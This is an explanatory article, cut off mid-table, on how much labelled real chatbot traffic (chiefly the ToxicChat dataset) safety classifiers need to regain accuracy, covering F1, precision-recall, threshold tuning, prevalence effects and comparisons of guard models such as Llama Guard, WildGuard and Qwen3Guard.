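# How much real chatbot traffic a safety classifier needs to regain its accuracy

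## What is a safety classifier, and what counts as in-domain data?

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, is a machine-learning model that labels messages to or from a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Chatbot operators use it to stop harmful requests before the chatbot answers them and harmful answers before a user sees them. Much of the data used to train and test these classifiers consists of messages that annotators or language models wrote for the purpose. A classifier that scores well on such data often does worse on real users' messages. Training it on labelled messages from a working chatbot recovers part of the lost accuracy, but human labels are expensive, so operators need to know how many are enough and whether the benefit carries over to other chatbots, other users and later months. Most of the public evidence comes from one dataset, ToxicChat, which holds about ten thousand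 messages collected from a single website over two weeks in 2023.

The classifier usually runs beside the chatbot. It checks the user's message first, and if it labels the message "unsafe", the service returns a refusal. Otherwise the chatbot answers, and the classifier can check the answer before it reaches the user. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a Meta model that checks both messages and answers, and treats these as separate tasks because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo.

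*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested such filters in place by putting several guard models around Tulu 2, an open language model. The test used 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all written in the style of jailbreaks (messages that try to trick a chatbot into dropping its rules). Without a filter, Tulu 2 complied with 79.8% of the harmful prompts. The team's own WildGuard model cut that to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 0.4%. A competing model, Aegis-Guard-Defensive, cut compliance to 12.4% but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 16%. Calling harmless messages unsafe is known as over-flagging, and it is the error that most users would notice on a service where nearly all messages are harmless.

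A safety classifier's verdicts depend on its labelling policy, the written rule for what counts as unsafe. Llama Guard's policy has six categories, including violence and hate, sexual content, and criminal planning. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Breeze Guard, a model for Taiwanese Mandarin built at MediaTek Research. Its policy has a category for false medical claims, which Llama Guard's lacks. Two classifiers can therefore disagree about a message even when each applies its own policy correctly.

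### Two common forms

The older form of safety classifier is a small encoder with a classification head. An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content, and the head is a thin extra layer that converts those numbers into a score. Developers fine-tune the whole network on labelled examples, adjusting its existing weights until the scores match the labels. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used an encoder called RoBERTa-base in this way. This form is still in use. For example, the classifier *opus moderation 4 large* is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-large, an encoder with 395 million parameters, and its training data includes the ToxicChat dataset.

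The other form is a language model that writes a verdict. Llama Guard, built from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, takes as input the policy in plain words, the conversation and a description of the required output. It writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a second line listing the violated categories. The probability it assigns to the first word serves as the score. Breeze Guard, with 8 billion parameters, can also write some reasoning before its verdict. The small moderation model in LMSYS's *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card* falls between the two forms because it combines an encoder with a text generator, which writes "positive" for toxic and "negative" for everything else.

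The number of labels a classifier needs depends partly on its form. An encoder with a new head has to learn the policy entirely from labelled examples, while a language model that takes the policy as part of its input can use it before seeing any examples from the deployment (the particular chatbot service, with its own users, purpose and rules).

### Curated data, real traffic and in-domain data

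Curated data consists of prompts that paid annotators, red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) or language models wrote for a dataset. For example, GPT-4 wrote this harmless prompt in WildGuard's training data: "What's the best way to fire away with questions in a debate?" The prompt includes the word "fire" so that a classifier learns not to react to violent vocabulary alone.

Real traffic is different because it includes messages that nobody wrote to test a classifier. On 10 April 2023, for example, a user of a free GPT-4 service asked for a very long and detailed shooting script, with background and dialogue, for a film scene in the style of John Waters in which a character prepares omelettes. The user let the model choose any setting that made sense and asked it to name the characters. No single word in the request determines its label.

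The omelette request is in *WildChat*, one of the two large public logs of real conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for consent to publish their chats. They collected 1,039,785 conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, with about 53% of the turns in English. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of user turns as toxic. *Trust No Bot* (2024) cautions that this way of collecting data may have attracted people with sensitive or disallowed tasks, so the rate may be higher than on an ordinary service.

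The other log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from the website where the research group LMSYS let visitors try and compare chatbots. It contains one million conversations with 25 models, collected from about 210,000 IP addresses between April and August 2023 (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI's moderation service flagged 5% of the conversations. The team says most of the visitors were hobbyists and researchers, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe the models.

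Message length gives a rough idea of how much real data differs from curated data, and how much real sources differ from each other. User messages average about 296 tokens (word fragments) in WildChat and 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, compared with 20 in Alpaca, a set of instructions that a language model generated. WildChat's standard deviation of about 1,600 tokens shows that a minority of very long messages greatly raises its average. Length alone does not separate real data from curated data, because Dolly, which experts wrote, averages 110 tokens, more than LMSYS-Chat-1M.

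In-domain data means labelled messages from the same source as the messages on which the classifier is tested. Data from any other source is out-of-domain, even if it is real traffic. WildChat, for example, contains real conversations but is out-of-domain for a bank's customer-service bot. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a borderline case when the test is ToxicChat, because both contain messages to the same public demo but their labels have different origins. The labels in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from OpenAI's moderation service, and WildChat also has only automatic labels, which are a weak substitute for human judgement. Two automatic classifiers flagged 8.12% and 6.05% of WildChat's user turns but agreed on only 3.73%, and when Zhao and colleagues checked the turns that only one had flagged, most were toxic.

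### How Lin and colleagues built ToxicChat

Much of the evidence depends on ToxicChat because it has human labels. Lin and colleagues built it from a random sample of messages that people sent between 30 March and 12 April 2023 to the online demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA. They kept only the first message of each conversation, dropped messages of fewer than three words, removed non-English messages with a language detector, and masked personal details. This left 10,166 messages, over 99% in English and 7.1% toxic.

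An automatic scorer first ruled out the messages least likely to be toxic, and four researchers labelled the rest using published definitions of offensive language. They agreed on 96.11% of a trial batch of 720 messages, but two people who each marked 7% of messages at random would agree about 87% of the time. After the trial, two annotators looked at each remaining message, the team discussed every conflict, and GPT-4 helped to find toxic messages that the annotators had missed. The team also labelled jailbreaks separately, and these made up 1.75% of the messages.

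Lin and colleagues then split the data at random into two halves, one for training and one for testing. According to *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024), the training half has 4,698 harmless messages and only 384 toxic ones, 113 of which are jailbreaks. The two halves are also very similar, because their messages come from the same website and the same fortnight, and the same annotators labelled them. An operator who trains a classifier on one month's messages and runs it on the next month's has a harder problem.

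### Measuring a classifier

Accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here because so few messages are toxic. The test half of ToxicChat has 4,721 harmless and 362 toxic messages, so a program that labels every message safe is right 92.9% of the time but catches no toxic messages. The usual measures instead use a table of the four possible outcomes. The invented numbers below describe 1,000 messages with a prevalence (the share of messages that are unsafe) of 7%.

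| | Classifier says "unsafe" | Classifier says "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message is unsafe | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Message is safe | 30 | 900 | 930 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, here 50/80, or 0.63. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags, here 50/70, or 0.71. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing. Accuracy in the example is 95%, only two points above the program that always answers "safe", whose F1 is zero. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall on unsafe messages (0.71) and the share of safe messages that pass (900/930, or 0.97). It is 0.84 in the example and 0.50 for the always-"safe"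 program.

All of these figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier labels a message unsafe. Suppose a lower threshold makes the same classifier flag 150 messages, including 60 of the 70 unsafe ones. Recall rises to 0.86, precision drops to 0.40 and F1 falls to 0.55. Thresholds vary widely in practice. Lin and colleagues used 0.7 for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer, on its provider's advice, while LMSYS used 0.02 for OpenAI's moderation service.

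The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, measures a classifier's performance across all thresholds rather than at a single one. To compute it, one lowers the threshold from the highest score to the lowest, plots precision against recall at each step, and takes the area under the curve. A perfect ranking, with every unsafe message above every safe one, gives 1. A random ranking gives roughly the share of messages that are unsafe, about 0.07 on ToxicChat. Inan and colleagues chose AUPRC because it focuses on the unsafe class and helps an operator pick a threshold. But it requires a numerical score for each message, so they could not compute it for GPT-4, which gave them only verdicts.

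Prevalence affects precision, and through it F1 and AUPRC, even when the classifier does not change. The classifier in the table has a recall of 0.71 and flags 3.2% of safe messages. On a test set of 500 unsafe and 500 safe messages, it would flag about 357 unsafe messages and 16 safe ones. Precision would rise from 0.63 to 0.96 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.82, while balanced accuracy would stay at 0.84. Curated test sets tend to have a similarly high share of unsafe messages. Half of the 400 prompts in Hsu and colleagues' Taiwanese benchmark are harmful, as are 65% of the 359 in AegisSafetyTest and all 100 in SimpleSafetyTests. Some of the fall in F1 between a curated test set and real traffic is therefore due to lower prevalence, and would occur even if the real messages were no harder to classify.

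Small counts of unsafe messages also make measurements less exact. ToxicChat's test half has 362 toxic messages, so a measured recall of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and differences of two or three points between classifiers may be noise.

### Label versions and test subsets

Scores on ToxicChat from different papers are not always comparable, because the dataset has appeared with more than one set of labels. Papers call the versions 1123 and 0124. The reported toxicity rate also varies slightly. The original paper gives 7.10% and the team's announcement gives 7.18%. *Toxicity Detection for Free* lists counts that work out to 7.3%, with jailbreaks at 2.0% instead of 1.75%.

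A larger difference comes from the choice of test messages. Some researchers use all 5,083 messages in the test half. Others, including Rao and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues, use only the 2,853 that a person labelled. All 362 toxic messages are in that smaller set, so 12.7% of its messages are toxic and recall is the same on both sets. The other 2,230 messages all count as harmless, so removing them can only reduce false alarms. Precision and F1 are therefore at least as high on the smaller set as on the full one. The original ToxicChat scores also come from the human-labelled part.

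*CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) reports an F1 of 0.55 for Llama Guard on all 5,083 messages in version 1123, while Rao and colleagues report 0.616 on the human-labelled subset. This gap of more than six points does not reflect the classifier's quality, but it is as large as some of the improvements that papers on guard models report.

Researchers also differ in how they reduce ToxicChat's two labels to one. *CantTalkAboutThis* used only the toxicity label, while Hsu and colleagues counted a message as harmful if it had either the toxicity or the jailbreak label. Neither choice works well for a policy about the chatbot's answers, because ToxicChat's annotators judged what the user typed. When *CourtGuard* (2026) examined cases where its policy-based verdict contradicted the ToxicChat label, the main causes included missing chatbot answers and jailbreak attempts that the chatbot had refused, both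 of which are safe under a rule about harmful answers.

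## How much accuracy is lost on real traffic, and how much returns without any training?

Safety classifiers score much lower on ToxicChat than on most curated test sets. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces the Alibaba Qwen team's own guard models, compares several classifiers on seven sets of prompts. WildGuard has an F1 of 0.889 on its own curated test set and 0.708 on ToxicChat. Llama Guard 3 scores 0.764 and 0.538 on the same two sets.

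Part of this fall occurs because unsafe messages are rarer in real traffic, which lowers F1 even if a classifier recognises them equally well. The default threshold may also suit other data, but an operator can correct it without training. In-domain training data has to make up only the remaining loss.

### The effect of prevalence

Suppose a classifier catches 85% of unsafe messages and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The table shows its results on 10,000 messages when half are unsafe, as in many curated sets, and when 7.1% are, as in ToxicChat.

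| | Half unsafe | 7.1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages caught | 4,250 of 5,000 | 604 of 710 |
| Safe messages flagged | 250 of 5,000 | 465 of 9,290 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

The classifier is the same in both columns, but its F1 drops by 0.21. To keep an F1 of 0.89 at the lower prevalence, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.4%. Every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests is harmful, so a program that flags everything gets a perfect score. Llama Guard 3's F1 of 0.995 on that set is therefore a poor guide to its value on a live service.

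A classifier's published precision and recall can be used to estimate how much of its drop in F1 comes from the smaller share of unsafe prompts in real traffic. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested several classifiers on ToxicChat and on XSTest, a hand-written set of 450 prompts, 200 of them unsafe. GPT-4, given a short instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe", had an F1 of 0.921 on XSTest and 0.604 on ToxicChat. Its scores imply that it flagged about 11% of the safe prompts in XSTest and about 7% of the harmless messages in ToxicChat. If ToxicChat had the same share of unsafe prompts as XSTest, and GPT-4's recall and false-alarm rate on it stayed the same, its F1 would be about 0.87. The difference in prevalence therefore explains roughly 26 of the 32 points that GPT-4 lost.

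Llama Guard's F1 also fell by about 30 points, from 0.819 to 0.517, but mostly because it missed more of the toxic messages. Its recall fell from 0.825 to 0.396, and prevalence does not affect recall. At XSTest's prevalence, the same calculation raises its ToxicChat F1 only to 0.56. Either Llama Guard could not tell ToxicChat's toxic messages from harmless ones, or it scored them higher than the harmless ones but still below its threshold.

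Averages over several benchmarks can hide the effect of prevalence. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made with NVIDIA, ranks classifiers by their average F1 on three datasets and gives ToxicChat and XSTest equal weight. A false-alarm rate that has little effect on a classifier's XSTest score can greatly lower its precision on ToxicChat, where harmless messages outnumber toxic ones by 13 to one.

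### Resetting the threshold

OpenAI's moderation service is the clearest case of a badly placed threshold. Xie and colleagues found that it ranks ToxicChat messages almost as well as Llama Guard, with an AUPRC of 0.604 against 0.635. But its F1 was only 0.246, against 0.517 for Llama Guard, because they computed it from the service's own yes-or-no flag, which caught just 14.5% of the toxic messages.

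Most toxic messages in ToxicChat get low scores from the service, but most harmless ones get even lower scores. *Toxicity Detection for Free* reports that only 14.9% of the toxic messages score above 0.5. With a threshold low enough to flag 10% of harmless messages, the service catches 86.2% of the toxic ones, and with a threshold that flags 1%, it catches 39.0%. On the full test half, these rates give F1 scores of about 0.54 and 0.51, and the best threshold is probably between them. Llama Guard reaches about 0.61 at a false-alarm rate of 1%. After a threshold reset, the two classifiers are about seven F1 points apart instead of 27.

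A lower threshold probably also explains most of the difference between two published scores for the OpenAI service. Lin and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.206 with the default flag. Three years later, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) listed the service at 0.614. LMSYS has used a threshold of 0.02 for the service, far below 0.5, which few toxic messages exceed. A newer version of the service and the newer 0124 labels may also have contributed. But Xie and colleagues also used the default flag and got an F1 of only 0.246, so changes to the service up to 2024 had made little difference by themselves.

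In Lin and colleagues' tests, a RoBERTa classifier trained on ToxicChat scored 0.721, about 51 points above OpenAI's default flag. Changing the OpenAI service's threshold recovers at least 33 of those points without any training, so at most about 18 can be credited to in-domain training.

Perspective API also has a higher F1 at lower thresholds. Lin and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.053 on ToxicChat at a threshold of 0.7. Xie and colleagues got 0.238 at a threshold of 0.5, using the highest of the service's six category scores. *Watch Your Language* (2023) tested Perspective on another dataset and reported an F1 of 0.64 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.40 at 0.7, and 0.10 at 0.9.

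Operators cannot just copy a threshold that worked elsewhere. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) searched for the best threshold for each of several hate-speech detectors. For OpenAI's older text moderation model, the best threshold was much higher than previously reported. On ToxicChat, by contrast, the best threshold is much lower than usual. Some detectors had nearly the same F1 across a broad range of thresholds, but Perspective and OpenAI's newer omni-moderation model did well only in a narrow range.

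An operator needs some labelled messages from the deployment to reset a threshold. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure for their own guard model, which gives each message a risk score from 0 to 100. They try every threshold on a small labelled validation set and keep the one with the highest F1. Their 400 validation examples came from a benchmark in which half the examples are unsafe to some degree. A random sample of 400 ToxicChat messages would contain only about 28 toxic ones, so a measured recall of 70% would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. A sample that size is large enough to detect a threshold as unsuitable as OpenAI's default, but too small for fine adjustment.

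The benefit of tuning the threshold also depends on how bad the default is. Ding and colleagues raised average F1 on prompts only from 0.803 to 0.818 by replacing default thresholds with tuned ones. For a filter built for Arabic, *FanarGuard* (2025) reports that using the midpoint of the scale instead of a tuned threshold lowered average F1 on five benchmarks by only 1.2–2.4%.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) deliberately test all classifiers at a threshold of 0.5. They argue that operators often do not know what share of their messages is unsafe, and so cannot choose the best threshold. This is fair for a service on its first day. Once the service has traffic, the operator can label a random sample and use it both to estimate the share and to set the threshold.

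### Corrections without labels

Some methods for correcting a classifier's scores without labels are unreliable on ToxicChat. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between how confident guard models are and how often they are right. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts on one test set with 90–100% confidence, far more than their accuracy justified. On ToxicChat, the average gap ranged from 8 to 21 percentage points across six models.

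Liu and colleagues then tried two corrections that need no labels. The first gives the model a blank message, measures its leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe", and removes that leaning from later scores. On ToxicChat this narrowed the gap for two models but widened it for four, including WildGuard, whose gap rose from 20 to 39 points. The second estimates the leaning from the average score over a batch of unlabelled messages, and it made all six models worse. They suspect that an uneven mix of safe and unsafe messages makes this method inaccurate. If nearly all messages are harmless, a low average score is correct and needs no adjustment.

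A third method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. It does not change which label is more probable, so F1 at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same.

### What a new threshold cannot repair

Changing the threshold doesn't change how a classifier ranks messages, so it cannot help when harmless messages rank above toxic ones. This matters most to operators who tolerate very few false alarms. *Toxicity Detection for Free* reports that, at one false alarm per thousand harmless messages, Llama Guard catches 5.3% of the toxic messages in ToxicChat and the OpenAI service catches 6.1%, even with the best threshold for that rate.

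Differences in labelling policy are another limit, although a threshold can sometimes compensate for them. The Qwen3Guard models sort messages into "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". Strict mode counts controversial messages as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. Switching from strict to loose mode raises the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 from 0.689 to 0.828 on ToxicChat, but lowers it from 0.914 to 0.760 on Aegis, a curated set. The two sets' annotators evidently used different standards for what counts as unsafe, so neither result on its own measures the model's skill.

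Ding and colleagues tested whether tuned thresholds can handle such differences. Their benchmark, FlexBench, grades each example's severity on five levels and draws the line between safe and unsafe at three different places. Even with a separate threshold for each line, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 0.830 under the strictest rule to 0.671 under the loosest. They take this as evidence that existing classifiers are brittle, but the share of unsafe examples also fell, from half under the strictest rule to a quarter under the loosest. That change alone would lower F1 from 0.83 to 0.71 for a classifier that catches 83% of unsafe prompts and flags 17% of safe ones, so brittleness may explain only a few of the 16 points.

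### Scores without ToxicChat training data

Better methods can recover accuracy without labeled data from the deployment. An early example is Xie and colleagues' detector GradSafe-Zero, which uses Llama 2 without changing its weights. It pairs each message with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, which shows how each weight would have to change to make that reply more likely. For unsafe messages, the gradients in certain parts of the model are similar, presumably because agreeing to any harmful request conflicts with the same safety training.

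Xie and colleagues used four example prompts to choose which parts of the model to examine. Two were safe, asking for a cake recipe and a story about pets. Two were unsafe, asking for fake news about China and, through a jailbreak, a pornographic story. They divided the model's weight matrices into about 2.5 million rows and columns and kept those whose gradients were similar for the two unsafe prompts but dissimilar for the safe ones. A new message's score is the average similarity, across those rows and columns, between its gradients and the stored unsafe ones. Messages that score above 0.25 are classified as unsafe.

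GradSafe-Zero reached an F1 of 0.707 and an AUPRC of 0.755 on ToxicChat. When Xie and colleagues asked the same Llama 2 model whether each message was safe, its F1 was only 0.373 because it flagged far too many harmless messages. So the model already contained much of the information needed to judge real traffic, but asking it directly did not extract that information. The method depends on the model's safety training, and its AUPRC on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574 with a version of Llama 2 that lacked such training. It also requires access to the model's weights and a gradient computation for every message. Xie and colleagues built a variant, GradSafe-Adapt, that learns from ToxicChat labels.

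General-purpose models have improved at the same task. *Toxicity Detection for Free* reports that GPT-4o, given only a prompt, caught 71.8% of toxic messages in ToxicChat while flagging 1.4% of harmless ones, which works out to an F1 of about 0.76. The F1 for GPT-4o-mini is about 0.63. Both models are old, so current ones may do better. Ding and colleagues tested GPT-5 on FlexBench, where it averaged 0.733 on prompts, slightly below the 0.751 for Qwen3Guard with tuned thresholds.

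For recent guard models, the main difficulty is finding out which were trained on ToxicChat. Islam and colleagues mark several that were, including GuardReasoner and LatentGuard. Their high scores show what is possible with in-domain training data, but are not evidence of performance without it. The table separates these models from the others. Its two GPT scores come from prompted models, whose makers do not publish full lists of training data.

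| Classifier | F1 on ToxicChat | ToxicChat in training data? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation, default flag | 0.246 | Unknown | Xie and colleagues |
| Llama Guard | 0.517 | No | Xie and colleagues |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.604 | Unknown | Xie and colleagues |
| GradSafe-Zero | 0.707 | No | Xie and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, prompted | about 0.76 | Unknown | Calculated from *Toxicity Detection for Free* |
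| FlexGuard | 0.744 | No | Ding and colleagues |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.776 | No | Lek and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.689 | Unknown | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 0.828 | Unknown | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 0.748 | Yes | Islam and colleagues |
| LatentGuard 8B | 0.812 | Yes | Islam and colleagues |

LLaDA-Guard has the best score of any classifier known to have had no ToxicChat training data, at 0.776. Lek and colleagues trained it on 40,000 examples from two other datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix. It hides parts of a message and measures whether it can fill them in better by assuming the message is safe or by assuming it is unsafe, rather than predicting a verdict directly. It ranks ToxicChat messages less well than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, with an AUPRC of 0.845 against 0.905, but its F1 at the fixed threshold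 of 0.5 is almost nine points higher. Qwen3Guard's low F1 at that threshold is therefore mostly due to the choice of threshold.

Qwen3Guard's 0.828 in loose mode is the highest score in the table, but the model may have been trained on ToxicChat. The Qwen team describes 1.19 million training examples, some synthetic and some labelled by people, without naming the sources of the human-labelled ones. The team also chose the better mode for each benchmark after seeing the scores. This can have inflated the result only slightly, because there were only two modes and they scored 14 points apart.

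The choice of curated training data also affects performance on real traffic. Islam and colleagues report that LEG, a lightweight classifier, scores 0.676 on ToxicChat when trained on Aegis 2.0 and 0.553 when trained on WildGuardMix. For their own 8-billion-parameter model, LR-Guard, the difference is only about one point, 0.704 against 0.693. A weak result without in-domain data may therefore reflect the wrong curated data or too small a model.

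The same off-the-shelf model can score very differently in different papers. The Qwen team reports 0.729 on ToxicChat for ShieldGemma 27B, a Google guard model, while Lek and colleagues report 0.302. Differences in test messages alone are unlikely to explain a 43-point gap, so the two teams probably prompted the model or set its threshold differently.

### The share of the gap closed

To compare in-domain training sets of different sizes, it helps to express each gain as a share of the largest gain available:

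share of the gap closed = (S(n) − S(0)) / (S(full) − S(0))

S(n) is the classifier's score after training on n in-domain examples, S(0) is its score before that training, and S(full) is its score after training on the whole in-domain set. All three scores should use the same classifier, test messages and measure, such as F1.

The share of the gap that training closes depends heavily on S(0), the score before training. Suppose a classifier scores 0.25 at its default threshold and 0.55 after the threshold is reset. Training on 500 messages raises the score to 0.65, and training on the full set raises it to 0.75. The 500 messages then close 80% of the gap if S(0) is measured at the default threshold, but 50% if it is measured at the reset threshold. The 80% figure includes the gain from resetting the threshold, which the operator could have had without training.

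Training on real traffic also moves the threshold indirectly. In early experiments, the Qwen team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in the training data made a classifier more permissive. More than 92% of ToxicChat's training half is harmless, so a classifier trained on it may flag fewer messages simply because it has learned that unsafe ones are rare. Resetting the threshold before measuring S(0), S(n) and S(full) separates this effect from what the classifier learns about the messages. The labels used for the reset must not come from the test set, and they count towards the total number of labels the classifier needs.

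AUPRC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a measured gain in AUPRC still depends on the starting value. In their comparison of training-set sizes, Xie and colleagues set Llama 2's AUPRC before training to zero, as the Llama Guard paper had done, because the model gave no exact answer from which to compute a probability. A random ranking would score about 0.07 on ToxicChat, so starting from zero makes the first few training examples look more valuable than they are.

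The formula also becomes unstable when S(0) is already close to S(full). LR-Guard, trained on ToxicChat, scores 0.837, six points above LLaDA-Guard and one point above Qwen3Guard in loose mode. The models differ and may have been tested on different subsets, but these small gaps suggest that a strong off-the-shelf classifier may leave little room for improvement. If the full training set adds only one or two points, random variation in the test can change the measured recovery from 20% of the gap to 80%, so the gain in F1 points is more useful.

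## What does training on a few thousand real messages achieve?

In 2023, a small encoder trained on ToxicChat's training half scored about 20 F1 points higher on the test half than the same encoder trained on the best of six older datasets. By 2026 the alternatives had improved, and ToxicChat's advantage over curated training data was 9 to 14 points for a language model with 8 billion parameters. The training half has only about 5,000 messages, fewer than 400 of them toxic.

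### The first comparison

Lin and colleagues tested whether existing toxicity data could replace labelled chatbot messages. They trained RoBERTa-base separately on each of six older datasets, on all six combined, and on ToxicChat's training half. They sampled from the larger datasets to keep the sizes similar, taking, for example, 8,000 of the 31,935 tweets in HSTA, a hate-speech collection. They trained each classifier five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. The table gives average scores on the human-labelled part of ToxicChat's test half. Jailbreak recall is the share of jailbreaks that the classifier flagged as toxic.

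| Training data | Type of text | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreak recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieReview | Film reviews | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HSTA | Tweets | 0.226 | 0.159 | 0.186 | 0.079 |
| Jigsaw | Online comments | 0.571 | 0.190 | 0.284 | 0.047 |
| ToxiGen | Text written by GPT-3 | 0.204 | 0.613 | 0.305 | 0.800 |
| RealToxicPrompts | Sentences from web pages | 0.369 | 0.675 | 0.477 | 0.377 |
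| ConvAbuse | Messages to older chatbots | 0.595 | 0.467 | 0.516 | 0.323 |
| All six combined | Mixed | 0.502 | 0.372 | 0.427 | 0.051 |
| ToxicChat | Messages to Vicuna | 0.759 | 0.687 | 0.721 | 0.835 |

The classifier trained on ToxicChat had the highest precision and recall. The classifier trained on RealToxicPrompts came within about a point of it on recall, but about five in eight of its flags were false alarms, compared with one in four for the ToxicChat classifier.

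The classifiers differ most in how many jailbreaks they catch. The six older datasets date from 2022 or earlier, before jailbreaks became common, while ToxicChat's training half contains 113 of them. ToxiGen's high jailbreak recall is weak evidence that its classifier recognizes jailbreaks, because four out of five of that classifier's flags were false alarms. ToxicChat's recall may also be inflated, because users copy jailbreaks from one another and a random split can put near-identical messages in both halves.

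Lin and colleagues also tried training on the chatbot's answers, expecting a refusal or a toxic reply to indicate that the user's message was toxic. Training on answers alone gave an F1 of 0.633. Training on messages and answers together gave 0.726, which is indistinguishable from the 0.721 for messages alone.

All of these scores use default thresholds, and the team did not publish AUPRC for the eight classifiers. Classifiers trained on some of the older datasets would probably have scored higher with a threshold suited to ToxicChat, so the 20-point advantage over ConvAbuse likely overstates how much the labels contributed.

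### Why ConvAbuse came closest

Of the six older datasets, only *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) consists of messages to chatbots. It draws on conversations with three systems: a voice assistant built for an Amazon competition, a Facebook Messenger bot that sold carbon offsets, and a version of ELIZA, the rule-based imitation of a psychotherapist. Eight gender-studies students labelled 6,837 user messages, and about 20% of their labels were "abusive".

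The team could not publish the Amazon data, so Lin and colleagues presumably trained on the about 4,200 messages from the other two systems. A classifier trained largely on what people typed to ELIZA between 2002 and 2007 therefore did better on messages from Vicuna's users than one trained on recent tweets or on text from GPT-3.

The abuse in ConvAbuse is unlike most misuse of a modern chatbot. About 92% of it targets the system itself, with insults such as "are you stupid", and roughly 40% of the abusive examples are sexual harassment. ELIZA's users wrote about seven words at a time, while people who misuse Vicuna can ask it for something, often politely and at length. In both datasets, people are addressing a machine, and both probably contain a good deal of sexual content.

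ConvAbuse's lead over the other older datasets is uncertain, however. Its F1 had a standard deviation of eight points across the five runs, so its four-point lead over RealToxicPrompts could be chance. RealToxicPrompts is unrelated to chatbots, but its labels cover a wide range of content, including profanity, threats, flirtation and sexually explicit text, and that breadth may have helped as much as ConvAbuse's chatbot source did.

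Combining all six datasets gave an F1 of 0.427, nine points below ConvAbuse alone. ConvAbuse's score varied so much across the five runs that this gap only suggests a real difference. The combination also scored five points below RealToxicPrompts alone, which is much firmer evidence that adding data reduced accuracy, since neither of those scores varied by more than a point or two between runs.

With the datasets combined, jailbreak recall fell to 5%, far below its level after training on ToxiGen, RealToxicPrompts or ConvAbuse alone. A likely reason is that the datasets' labelling policies contradict each other. The combination also includes film reviews, which did not help the classifier when used alone and may have trained it to treat most text as harmless. Lin and colleagues did not remove the datasets one at a time, so it is unclear which of them caused the drop.

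More data from elsewhere can sometimes make up for a lack of in-domain data. Cercas Curry and colleagues trained BERT, an encoder similar to RoBERTa, to detect abuse in ConvAbuse. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless messages, which is usually higher than F1 on the unsafe class alone. Training on ConvAbuse gave 0.889. A sample of Wikipedia comments of similar size gave 0.837, but the full Wikipedia set, about 40 times larger, gave 0.884. An insult to a chatbot is much like an insult to a Wikipedia editor, so a large enough set of comments covers most of what the classifier has to learn. Training on similar comments from the Jigsaw dataset gave an F1 of only 0.284 on ToxicChat, because requests to a chatbot have no close counterpart in those comments.

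### The same comparison in 2026

Islam and colleagues made a similar comparison with LR-Guard, which uses Llama-3.1-8B, a language model far larger than RoBERTa-base. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices alongside them. They trained separate versions on Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, with the same settings and three random seeds each.

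The classifier trained on ToxicChat scored an F1 of 0.837 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.704 for the one trained on Aegis 2.0 and 0.693 for the one trained on WildGuardMix. In-domain data therefore added 13 to 14 points, even though ToxicChat is the smallest of the three training sets. Standard deviations across seeds were about one point or less. The classifier trained on ToxicChat did worst of the three on WildGuardMix's test, so the gain is specific to the source.

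The next table shows where the gain comes from. Its counts are calculated from the error rates that Islam and colleagues report for one of the three seeds.

| Training data | Toxic messages caught, of 362 | Harmless messages flagged, of 4,721 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 312 | 209 | 0.60 |
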